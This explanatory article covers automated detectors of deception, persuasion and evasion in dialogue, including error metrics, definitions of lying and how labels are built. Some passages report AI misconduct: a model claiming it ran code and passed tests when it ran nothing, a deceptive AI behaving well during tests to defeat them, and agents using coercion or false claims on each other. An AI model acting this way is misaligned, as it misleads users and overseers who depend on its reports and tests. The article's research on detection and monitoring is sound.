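# How reliably automated detectors identify deception, persuasion and evasion in dialogue text

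## What the detectors do and how their errors are counted

Automated *detectors* of deception, persuasion and evasion are computer programs that label the text of a conversation. They mark a statement as a likely lie, a sentence as an attempt to persuade, or an answer as a failure to address the question. A detector can be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a language model that follows written instructions. Researchers have built detectors for investigative interviews, court testimony, negotiations, games, political interviews and company earnings calls, and more recently for conversations with AI models. A *turn* is what one speaker contributes before another speaks, and a *transcript* is the written record of the whole conversation.

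An invented conversation illustrates all three tasks. A man is selling a car that had its gearbox replaced at a garage in March. A buyer asks him whether the car has ever had mechanical trouble. He says it has never needed a repair, and adds that the car is so solid she would never lie awake worrying about her children's safety. She asks why he is selling it. He replies that the tyres are nearly new.

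A deception detector would take the claim about repairs and return a score from 0 to 1, say 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the claim. A persuasion detector would pick out the remark about the children and label it with a tactic, such as emotional appeal. An evasion detector would take the buyer's last question and the reply together as input. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a public competition on evasive answers in US presidential interviews. Under the labels of that competition, SemEval-2026 Task 6, the output should be "Dodging", one of nine types of reply, which falls under the broader category "Ambivalent".

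Unless someone supplies the garage's invoice, the deception detector scores the answer about the gearbox from its wording alone. A high score means that the answer resembles the lies in the detector's training data more than it resembles the truths.

### From conversation to flag

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on detecting human lies from text. In the typical pipeline it describes, researchers collect statements that they have some way to tell are true or false, convert the text into numbers, train a model on those numbers, and apply the model to a statement.

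Ground truth is the label that researchers take as correct. They can obtain it by telling people when to lie. *Linguistic Cues to Deception and Perceived Deception in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) uses recordings of 340 people who interviewed each other in pairs. Each person first filled in a questionnaire of 24 biographical items and invented false answers to a random half of them, so researchers can tell from the questionnaire which answers are lies.

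A detector can convert text into numbers simply by counting words. Levitan and colleagues used a program to measure how often words from 93 categories, such as pronouns, words of certainty and words about family, occur in each answer. A classifier such as logistic regression then multiplies each count by a weight learned from the training examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Nearly half of the 6,136 models that Loconte and colleagues catalogued are older statistical models of this kind. Newer systems use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces, with similar values for texts with similar meanings.

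A prompted language model needs no hand-made features. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Miah, Anika and colleagues, defines the input *x* as a prompt *p* joined to the text *t*. The model returns *y* = *f*(*x*), which is either "Truthful" or "Deceptive". The prompt may also contain a few labelled examples.

When a detector returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. A language model that returns only a label has no visible threshold, but the wording of its instructions also affects how readily it flags a response. The monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) is a language model that labels other language models' responses with one of three flags for kinds of deception, or with "none". Its instructions state that a false statement is not automatically deceptive, and that "none" is the right answer whenever the evidence fits an innocent explanation about as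 well as a deceptive one. Without that guidance, the monitor would probably flag more of the same responses.

### Statement, turn, speaker or transcript

A detector's error rate depends on how much text it labels at a time. In the car sale, the seller's lie and his emotional appeal are in the same turn, so a detector that gives each turn one label can't label them separately. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), which introduced a widely used collection of conversations about donating to charity, avoids this by labelling each sentence.

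In an example from Levitan and colleagues, an interviewee asked about her mother's job falsely says "My mother is a doctor", then truthfully adds that her mother worked late and that she felt neglected. The answer as a whole is deceptive, although most of it is true. The interview recordings have labels for both the whole answer and its parts, because the questionnaire fixed the status of the whole answer and the interviewees pressed a key for true or false as they spoke.

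Every feature set that Levitan and colleagues tried did better with longer segments of text. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on the word-category counts. It was right 65.75% of the time with only the first turn after each question and 72.78% of the time with the replies to follow-up questions included, on a test set drawn from the same answers. The longer segments improved the results even though the automatic procedure that drew their boundaries assigned only 77.8% of turns correctly in a hand-checked sample.

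Labels can also be assigned to a speaker and applied to everything that speaker says. *RogueAI* (2026) studies a game in which a player acts as a detective and questions AI agents. It labels all 2,269 agent turns as truthful or deceptive according to the agent's role in that session, so a deceptive agent's accurate replies count as deceptive text. The deceptive agents used three times as many question marks per turn as the truthful ones (0.36 against 0.12), which is good evidence of how agents behave in that role but weaker evidence of what a lie looks like. The significance test treated every turn as independent, although turns from the same session share an agent and a player, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

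Detecting evasion requires both a question and its answer. Interviewers often ask two or three things at once, and a politician may answer one of them fully and ignore the rest. The SemEval organisers therefore split compound questions into single ones before anyone labelled the answers.

Dialogue poses a further difficulty that reviews and essays do not. Skillicorn and Lamb point out in *Extending Textual Models of Deception to Interrogation Settings* that speakers influence each other's wording, so a suspicious phrase in an answer may come from the question. They tried to subtract the question's influence from the answer, but the correction did not work as they had expected.

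A detector's error rate per turn cannot be used as its error rate per conversation, because small error rates add up over many turns. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest turns and its mistakes are independent. In an honest transcript of 40 turns, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87%.

### Counting the errors

Take an invented test with 100 lies and 100 truths. The detector catches 70 of the lies and raises 20 false alarms.

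| | Flagged as a lie | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Truths | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Here, 70 of the 90 flagged statements were lies, or 78%. Precision falls as lies become rarer in the material.

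Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies (70%) and the accuracy on truths (80%), which is 75% here. It equals plain accuracy in this test because the two groups are the same size. In a set of 190 truths and 10 lies, a detector that flagged nothing would have a plain accuracy of 95% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The detector matches the ground truth on 150 of the 200 statements, a rate of 0.75. It flags 45% of the statements, and a program that flagged 45% at random would match the ground truth half the time (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.5). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human labellers. A high value then shows that the labellers agree, but they could still both be wrong.

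All of these figures are for a single threshold. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 85 lies and raise 40 false alarms, so its recall would be much higher but its balanced accuracy would fall to 72.5%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truths score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and a truth, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector in actual use still needs a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that the chosen threshold is suitable.

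Tasks with several categories are usually scored by macro-F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores. A category's F1 is twice the product of its precision and recall, divided by their sum. In the worked table, F1 is 0.74 for lies and 0.76 for truths, so macro-F1 is 0.75. The averaging matters when categories differ in size. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of the competition's training answers are ambivalent, 31% clear replies and 10% clear refusals to reply. A program that labelled every such answer "Ambivalent" would be right 59% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.74 for that category and zero for the other two, giving a macro-F1 of 0.25.

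Giving every category equal weight also lets a few answers strongly affect the score. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the competition uses macro-F1, and partial answers make up only 2% of the data. At that rate, a set of 308 answers, the size of the competition's development set, would contain about six partial answers, which would determine a ninth of the score on the nine-type task.

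### The human baseline

Untrained people are a weak baseline for automated deception detectors. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages of just under a minute. Across the studies, judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best group in any study averaged 73% and the worst 31%. The 54% is effectively a balanced accuracy, because Bond and DePaulo averaged the success rates on lies and on truths. Judges did about as well from written transcripts as from sound or from video with sound, and worse from silent video.

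The average hides a tendency to believe. People correctly accepted 61% of the truths but caught only 48% of the lies. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias and measure it as the share of all messages, true or false, that a judge believes. Bond and DePaulo put it at roughly 56%. The figure for the detector in the worked table above would be 55%. The leading explanation is truth-default theory, which *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises. The theory holds that people assume honesty until something makes them doubt it, because most communication is honest. This assumption does little harm in ordinary life, but it leads to more errors in most of these experiments, where half of the messages were lies.

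In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ largely because judges set different thresholds for suspicion, and much less because some judges are better at telling lies from truths. They also computed *d*′, a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the gap in apparent honesty between truths and lies, measured in standard deviations, and it averaged 0.24. If apparent honesty follows bell curves of equal width for lies and truths, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

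Language models can show the same pattern. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models judge whether 700 statements were honest, with and without access to the writings behind one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was about 54.5% either way, but the share of statements the models judged honest ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on the theory supplied.

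Detection is automated partly because people judge deception poorly and partly because manual methods take a lot of labour. Structured methods, in which trained people score a transcript for details and inconsistencies, are about 70% accurate, but someone has to conduct the interview or code every page. Software can process thousands of statements, and Loconte and colleagues report a pooled accuracy of 74.4% for automated methods. In the interviews studied by Levitan and colleagues, the human interviewers were right 56.75% of the time, against 72.78% for the best classifier. This comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which had learned from thousands of labelled answers in the same game.

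Scale is also the main reason to apply these tools to AI models, which produce far more dialogue than people could read. Loconte and colleagues leave deception by language models out of their review as a separate field of research, and detectors there do have different evidence to work with. Besides the model's final answer, the monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* receives the model's written reasoning and a reference answer for each test question, neither of which is available to an interviewer who has only a suspect's words.

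## Defining deception, persuasion and evasion from text alone

The standard definitions of lying, deceiving, persuading and evading all depend on facts that a transcript leaves out, such as what the speaker believed or what the listener would otherwise have done. A researcher labeling statements for a detector therefore often can't tell from the text alone whether a statement was a lie.

### What each definition requires

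Philosophers disagree on how to define lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition. Under this definition, a liar makes a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement is still a lie if it turns out to be true or if nobody believes it.

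In the traditional sense, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. Deception, unlike lying, therefore has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. A person can deceive by packing a suitcase for a trip she will not take, or by keeping quiet. Researchers who build detectors usually drop the success requirement and call a statement deceptive if the speaker was trying to mislead. Even then, the label depends on what the speaker believed and intended, which a transcript doesn't record.

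Persuasion can mean an attempt or a result. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that try to sway each other. They define persuasion as a process in which one agent supplies information, arguments or framings that another agent takes into its reasoning, so that it comes to prefer the requested action. Whether that happened depends on what the second agent would have done anyway, so they ran the same scenarios with and without an instruction to influence and compared how often the second agent approved the request. A single transcript shows only one of those two conditions. A detector that picks out emotional appeals therefore labels attempts, because a donor who gives after such an appeal may have meant to give all along.

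Evasion is a relation between a question and an answer. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) labels answers from company earnings calls by how far they address the "question core", which may be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a reason. If an analyst asks how much margins will fall, a detailed account of cost-cutting without a figure is not a full answer. The transcript contains the question, but the labeller still has to work out what a full answer would be. Of the three acts, evasion depends least on anyone's state of mind. State of mind still matters if the label is to mean a deliberate dodge, because a manager who does not know the figure may give the same reply as one who is hiding it.

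### One sentence in six situations

In the car sale described earlier, the seller says that the car has never needed a repair. In the table, his words stay the same but the circumstances change. The last two columns follow the traditional definitions, with "attempt to deceive" covering any effort to create a false belief.

| Circumstances | True? | Does he believe it? | Lie? | Attempt to deceive? |
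|---|---|---|---|---|
| He paid for a new gearbox in March. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The previous owner replaced the gearbox and never told him. | No | Yes | No | No |
| A dishonest garage charged him for a new gearbox, but the old one was sound and is still in the car. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car has stood unused in a barn since it was new, and he wants the buyer to think that it has proved reliable. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
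| He is joking with a friend while they wait beside the car for a tow truck. | No | No | No | No |
| He is rehearsing a sales pitch with a colleague who plays the buyer. | No | No | No | No |

The sentence is false in four of these six situations, but only one of those four is an attempt to deceive. Both situations in which it is true are attempts to deceive. A longer transcript would probably reveal the joke and the rehearsal, since the friends would mention the tow truck and the colleagues would discuss the pitch. It would help much less with the first four rows, where the seller has good reason to talk the same way in each.

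The third row is based on a story by Jean-Paul Sartre that Mahon discusses. A prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade has gone there, and the guards arrest the comrade. Under the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, although what he said was true and he did not deceive anyone about where the comrade was.

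### Falsehood and intent

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, call factual correctness and deceptive intent "mutually independent". In their two-sentence example, the writer describes the Colosseum in Rome as an iconic ancient amphitheatre, then claims that their family owns a secret underground passage leading to it. The passage is almost certainly an invention, and the text as a whole is deceptive because its author intends to deceive. A program that checked the text against an encyclopedia would confirm the first sentence but probably find nothing about the second.

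This example shows that a deceptive text can contain true sentences, but it doesn't quite show that falsehood and intent are independent, because the deceptive part is presumably false too. In a clearer example from the same paper, someone who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth writes the opposite to seem informed, and so makes a true statement deceptively. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) gives the reverse case, in which a person who sincerely argues that the Earth is flat is wrong without being deceptive.

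The 2024 paper uses 1,031 German texts, each arguing for one of 30 statements. Nineteen of the statements are true, such as that camels store fat in their humps, and eleven are false, such as that eating watermelon seeds can cause indigestion. A text counts as deceptive if its writer argued against their own belief, whether or not the statement is true.

Both honest and deceptive statements can be true or false, but truth and honesty can still be related in practice. How much a fact-check reveals about honesty depends on how likely the speaker was to know the truth. Most people know whether they have paid for a new gearbox, so a false statement about it is good evidence of a lie. A false statement about watermelon seeds is much weaker evidence, because many people are mistaken about them.

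Language models tend to miss the distinction between factual correctness and honesty. Velutharambath and colleagues examined the explanations that models gave for their mistakes and found that the models had treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty.

Researchers have responded to the missing evidence of intent in three ways. Some keep intent in the definition and look for evidence of it, some replace it with a comparison against known facts, and some measure how the listener's beliefs change.

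### Defining deception by intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, keep intent in their definition of deception. They focus on "strategic deception", meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They exclude errors and false statements that the model makes without meaning to deceive.

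Their main argument for focusing on intentional deception is that other misleading behaviour is easier to deal with. A chatbot's flattery may do real harm, but developers can measure it in tests and adjust the training. An AI system that was trying to deceive its developers might behave well during tests to defeat them, so a separate detector would be most useful there. Intent also matters when judging people, since a mistaken witness and a perjurer can give the same false testimony, but only the perjurer has committed an offence.

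Evidence of intent is hard to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned that whining opens the door, with no idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. An experimenter could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by making the owner visibly sceptical and watching whether the dog changes its behaviour. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation.

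Evidence of intent includes how the speaker would have behaved in different circumstances. Researchers can test this with an AI model by rerunning the conversation under altered instructions, but they cannot rerun a court hearing or a job interview. Even with a model, it may remain unclear whether it was playing a part or had come to accept what it said.

Some labels would remain in dispute even if we knew everything in the speaker's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying describes a witness who gives false testimony for fear of the defendant, knowing that nobody in court will believe him because the evidence is overwhelming. He does not intend to deceive anyone, so under the traditional definition he is not lying. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that he is lying, because a witness vouches for the truth of what he says.

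On Carson's account, if two hardened negotiators each expect the other to misstate their limits, neither is vouching for the truth when naming a highest price, so a false figure is not a lie. The same figure could be a lie between strangers. This is a problem for detectors used on negotiations, because a researcher would have to know what each side expected of the other to label the figure.

### Defining deception by the known facts

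*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) defines deception without reference to intent. In ASSERT, a Microsoft system for auditing AI models, a language model called the judge model follows written instructions to score conversations between the audited model and a simulated user. The team rejected limiting deception to intentional falsehoods because nobody can identify intent from the transcript alone. They also rejected counting only plainly false statements, which would have left out omissions and invented sources.

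In their definition, deception is a material misrepresentation measured against a "reference basis", the set of documents, scenario facts and records of the model's actions that the audit treats as true. A model misrepresents something if it makes a claim that conflicts with the reference basis, or presents a claim as more certain or better sourced than that basis supports. It can do either directly, by implication or by selective omission. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides.

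In one of their examples, a model reports that it ran some code and passed the tests, but the transcript shows that it ran nothing. The judge does not need to ask what the model was trying to achieve. Clearly signalled fiction and role-play do not count as misrepresentation, and a specific, consistent hedge can keep a statement from counting as a commitment. A later correction does not cancel an earlier misrepresentation.

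The strongest argument for this approach is that other people can check the label. Two reviewers with the same transcript and documents can point to the passage that conflicts with the claim. The definition also suits users, who may make the same bad decision whether or not the model's misleading claim was deliberate.

The statement has to be compared with documents, which an auditor who writes the scenario can supply but an interviewer usually can't. Reviewers may also disagree about what a statement implies or whether an omission matters. Even with the definition written out in detail, the share of the same 120 conversations rated acceptable ranged from 80% to 95% across three judge models.

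The choice also limits what a flag means. Fogliato and colleagues state that their results support claims about observable misrepresentation, but not about intent or private belief. A headline saying that a model "lies" in a given share of conversations would go beyond what they measured.

### Defining deception by the listener's beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, look at the effect on the listener. They had pairs of language models hold conversations. In one example, a seller wants a buyer to come and see a house, which is described by a list of yes-or-no facts. Another language model reads the conversation and estimates which facts the buyer believes at each point.

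Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is the change in the listener's distance from the truth, divided by the number of turns that the speaker took:

*R* = (*d*<sub>end</sub> − *d*<sub>start</sub>) / *n*

The distance *d* is the gap between the listener's belief and the truth, summed over all the facts. When every belief is a yes or no, *d* is the number of facts the listener has wrong. A positive result means the listener ended up further from the truth.

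Suppose that four facts matter in the car sale: the car has had a repair, its tyres are nearly new, it has had one owner, and it passed its last inspection. At first the buyer suspects a repair and is wrong only about the tyres, which she thinks are old, so *d* is 1. The seller's claim that the car has never needed a repair removes her suspicion and raises *d* to 2. After one turn, the score is (2 − 1) / 1 = 1.

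In his next turn, the seller tells her the truth about the tyres. Now *d* is back to 1, and the score over two turns is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, even though the buyer still believes the lie. The formula adds up all the facts, so accurate information about one can offset a lie about another.

The main evidence for belief misalignment as a measure of deception is its agreement with human ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were, 15 from each of four tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then correlated the ratings with belief misalignment and four other measures. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

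| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that a judge model considers intended to deceive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of turns that a judge model considers deliberately false | 0.609 |
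| Deception rating | Average score from 1 to 5 that a judge model gives each turn | 0.584 |

Sixty dialogues are too few to settle the ranking. If they count as independent observations, a rough 95% interval for the top correlation runs from 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the value for deceptive regret. Deceptive regret's second place is also odd, because the measure does not distinguish between moving the listener towards the truth and moving them away from it. The raters may have been responding partly to how much the speaker influenced the listener. The comparison with falsehood is also imperfect, because the judge's instructions asked about *deliberately* false information, which made intent part of that measure too.

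Another problem is that nobody observes the listener's beliefs. A language model infers them from the same text that any other detector would read. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would understate deception with a sceptical listener and overstate it with one who reads too much into small cues. Their listeners were not instructed to suspect anything. If a wary buyer ignored the seller's claim about repairs, the claim would score zero, although the seller would have told the same lie.

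### Omissions, misleading truths and honest mistakes

The definitions give different results in hard cases such as omissions. Under an intent-based definition, an omission is deceptive if the speaker kept silent to leave a false impression. Philosophers disagree about whether silence that merely keeps someone ignorant is deceptive, and a transcript seldom shows why a speaker left something out. Under ASSERT's definition, a model deceives the user if it reports a plan as approved but omits that the approval depends on a safety review. The judge can see this only because the documents mention the review. An incomplete answer that leaves no misleading impression does not count as deception.

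Belief misalignment misses false beliefs that the listener already held and the speaker chose to leave alone, because its formula records only changes in belief. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a potential donor asks a charity worker for success stories from past projects. The donor already believes, falsely, that the charity has helped 100 children. The worker replies with the true amount of money that the charity has raised. The donor's estimated belief about the 100 children doesn't change, so it adds nothing to the score.

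Misleading truths are easy to classify by intent if the intent is known. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the statement may have been true because it was in the present tense, but listeners could conclude that there had never been one. If the statement was true and he intended that conclusion, he was trying to deceive them without lying. Philosophers call such a statement a *palter*. ASSERT's definition covers palters because it includes what a statement implies, but the judge must then decide what a reasonable user would infer.

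A listener-based measure could in principle avoid that decision by looking at what the listener inferred. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume wrongly that it has many bedrooms. In their opposite case, a seller falsely calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly concludes that it has many bedrooms. The number of bedrooms is what she cares about most, so the lie may leave her better informed. They left such links between facts out of their experiments because they expected human raters to have trouble judging them.

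The definitions differ most over honest mistakes. A definition based on intent excludes them. ASSERT's definition includes them if they are material, so a model that misreads a document gets the same label as one that misreports it on purpose. The judge may consider only what the model could have known by that turn, but a speaker who is confidently wrong still gets the label. For example, a seller who had never heard about the new gearbox would still be presenting as settled something he had no way of knowing. Belief misalignment also includes honest mistakes, since a sincere error can move the listener just as far from the truth as a lie.

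Whether a definition of deception includes honest mistakes matters much more in some uses than in others. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot misleads customers can reasonably count honest mistakes, because the customers lose the same money either way. An employer who used the same detector on staff would accuse people of dishonesty for misremembering a date. The employer would not see this problem in the detector's error rate, because the definition used to test it counts flags on honest mistakes as correct.

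### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The boundaries of persuasion are also unclear. Smith, Guo and colleagues distinguish it from deception and coercion by how each influences the listener. Persuasion uses arguments and framings, deception uses false information, and coercion uses penalties or the threat of them. The car seller would be persuading if he truthfully pointed out how little fuel the car uses, deceiving if he falsely claimed that someone else was coming at five o'clock to buy it, and coercing if he threatened to report the buyer to her employer unless she signed.

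The three often occur together. A threat may work better with a justification that helps the listener give in, and a speaker can add false information to make it seem that there is no way out. To study them separately, the team told an AI agent to use only one kind of influence and had language models check the transcripts for breaches. These graders marked a claim as false if it contradicted the scenario documents. After each run, the agent had to report whether it had said anything it believed to be false. A detector that reads ordinary dialogue would not have this evidence about the facts and the speaker's beliefs.

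The listener's explanation may not show which kind of influence the speaker used. Most of the models that used coercion made explicit threats. In the scenarios where one agent had to approve another's request, approvals rose somewhat when the instructions called for coercion, but the approving agent never gave a threat as its reason.

An argument that relies on an invented statistic is deception under the definition in *Inter-Agent Influence*. A detector of persuasion tactics that labels only the form of an appeal could classify the same argument as logical argument, whether or not the statistic is real. The two labels would differ even if both schemes were applied correctly.

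Manipulation is harder still to separate from persuasion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most attempts to define it treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as a form of trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. None of these definitions fits every case. Nagging and peer pressure are neither hidden nor obviously tricks, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking work on the emotions and may add no new information, but few people would call them manipulation.

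Some of these disputes concern accurate statements. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it. The information is the same, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks that wording for its effect is manipulating the patient.

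An appeal to guilt may be fair moral argument if the listener is about to do something seriously wrong, but the same words would be manipulative if she had nothing to feel guilty about. A detector can recognise the appeal, but it would also need to know whether the guilt was deserved before labelling it as manipulation.

Researchers also disagree about how the categories relate. Work on AI safety often treats deception as a form of manipulation, and manipulation as a form of persuasion, so a false claim about a rival buyer would carry all three labels. Smith, Guo and colleagues treat persuasion and deception as alternatives, so the same claim would count only as deception. Datasets built on these two schemes could label the same sentence differently, and a detector trained on one would appear to make errors on the other.

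### Evasion and deception

Ma and colleagues distinguish deception, in which a speaker says something false, from evasion, in which a speaker appears cooperative but avoids the core of the question. In their account, a direct answer follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of relation, the principle that contributions to a conversation should be relevant, while a fully evasive answer breaks it.

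A lie can answer a question directly. If the buyer asks whether the car has ever had mechanical trouble and the seller falsely replies that it has never needed a repair, he has addressed her question, so an evasion detector should not flag the reply. An evasive answer can also be honest. In the EvasionBench data, an analyst asks an executive for a preview of new products, and he replies that he probably can't say much and that people will have to wait and see. This counts as fully evasive, although he is open about declining to answer.

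Research on why people evade questions also gives reasons to distinguish evasion from deception. Ma and colleagues cite Janet Bavelas and her co-authors, who argued in 1990 that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. A politician who has to choose between offending one group of voters and another may say something vague without wanting anyone to believe a falsehood. In 1993, Peter Bull and Kate Mayer identified 43 techniques that politicians use to avoid answering questions. Some are open, such as refusing to reply, while others give the appearance of an answer.

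Evasion can become deception when the listener takes an irrelevant reply for an answer. People normally assume that a reply is relevant, and they infer whatever would make it relevant. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but it implies that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went on a date with him the night before.

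Mary's reply is evasive because John asked a yes-or-no question and she answered neither yes nor no. If she means him to conclude that she has not seen Valentino, the reply is also an attempt to deceive, even though it contains no false statement. A definition of deception that requires a false statement would label the reply only as evasive, while one based on intent would label it as both evasive and deceptive. A detector that can give each turn only one label will miss one of these. Two separate detectors could both flag the reply correctly, but the deception detector would need to know about the date.

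## How deception by people is labelled

A transcript rarely shows what a speaker knew or intended, so researchers get the labels for a deception detector from other sources. They may tell people to lie, ask speakers to mark their own lies, use the hidden facts of a game, look up a court's verdict or collect other people's impressions. Each method introduces its own errors, which a detector trained on the labels learns.

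### Instructions to lie

The simplest way to collect lies is to ask people to write them. *Cognitive Computing Frameworks for Scalable Deception Detection in Textual Data* (2025) describes how Alicia von Schenk and colleagues did this with people they recruited online. Each person first wrote truthfully about their plans for the coming weekend and added a short justification. They then chose an activity they did not intend to do and wrote a message claiming they would do it. Participants did not know in advance that they would have to lie, and they earned £2 if their lie convinced another person. Of the 986 people recruited, 768 passed the checks on length, clarity and consistency. They supplied 1,536 messages, half of them lies.

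The researchers know which instruction applied to each message, but they can't check whether the writer followed it. One participant may have presented a vague idea as a firm plan. Another may have described last month's hike as next Saturday's, so that almost every detail of the lie except the date was true. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that people build lies out of similar real experiences and add invented details to accounts that are supposed to be truthful.

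The two sets of messages also differ in ways unrelated to honesty. Everyone wrote the true message first, only the true messages came with a justification, and the bonus was offered for lies. A classifier given the justifications along with the messages could label every message correctly by checking whether it had a justification.

Researchers can check a lie if it concerns something they can see. In a mock crime, for example, they know what the participant did because they staged it. In "Box of Lies", a game on an American talk show, one celebrity describes an object in a box to another and is allowed to lie about it, so anyone who has seen the object can check the description. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which puts several deception datasets into one format, includes statements from 25 videos of the game.

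### The speaker's own report

In 2020 Denis Peskov and colleagues published a dataset in which people labelled their own lies. The speakers were playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then all move their armies at once. Promises aren't binding, so players form alliances and break them. According to *PU-Lie* (2025), the dataset contains 17,289 private messages from 12 complete games.

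A message can have two labels. The sender marks whether it is a lie, and the receiver marks whether it seems to be one. Suppose Italy promises to leave Austria alone while planning to attack, and marks the promise as a lie. If Austria marks it as true, the deception has worked. If Austria also marks it as a lie, Austria has detected the deception. If Italy instead means the promise and Austria marks it as a lie, the labels record a false suspicion. A model that detects lies should be trained on the sender's labels, while a model of what people find believable should be trained on the receiver's.

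The senders marked about 4.5% of the messages (roughly 780) as lies. In *UNIDECOR*'s version, which has more than 13,000 messages, intended lies and perceived lies each make up less than 5%. Because some messages have no label, *PU-Lie* trains its detector with a method that treats unlabelled messages as a mixture of lies and truths, instead of assuming that they are all honest.

Self-report is the only one of these methods in which speakers report their own intent. If a player sincerely promises support and changes her mind an hour later, her message keeps its truthful label, although an observer who saw only the broken promise might call it a lie. But nobody can check the sender's answer. Players may press the wrong button or forget to press one. They may also disagree about what a lie is. For example, a player who keeps quiet about an attack may not think his friendly message is dishonest.

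A label also covers the whole message. In one message labelled deceptive, Italy asks whether the two players are friends and then claims that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth". The question gets the same label as the claim, even though only the claim can be false.

Many of the labelled lies are not about strategy. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of detecting deceptive proposals in negotiation, sorted the lies by type and found that deceptive moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages, or less than two-fifths of the self-reported lies. A detector could therefore do well on the whole dataset while missing most of the lies that decide games.

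### Hidden roles and private knowledge

Games can also supply labels without relying on anyone to report who lied. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, transcribed 150 sessions of an American television show from the 1950s. In each session, three contestants claim to be the same person. The host reads a sworn statement of facts about that person, and four judges question the contestants and vote on which one is real. The two imposters may lie, but the real person must answer truthfully.

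The real person's identity is certain, but it doesn't establish which answers were deceptive. An imposter posing as the mountaineer Edmund Hillary, who was the real contestant in one session, could truthfully say that Everest is in the Himalayas. The real Hillary also had a reason to mislead, because each wrong vote by the judges earned the three contestants $250 to share. Hazra and Majumder point out that this made half-truths an attractive strategy for the real contestant, who was not allowed to lie. A contestant's role is the right label for their models' task, which was only to identify the real person, but it would be a poor label for individual answers.

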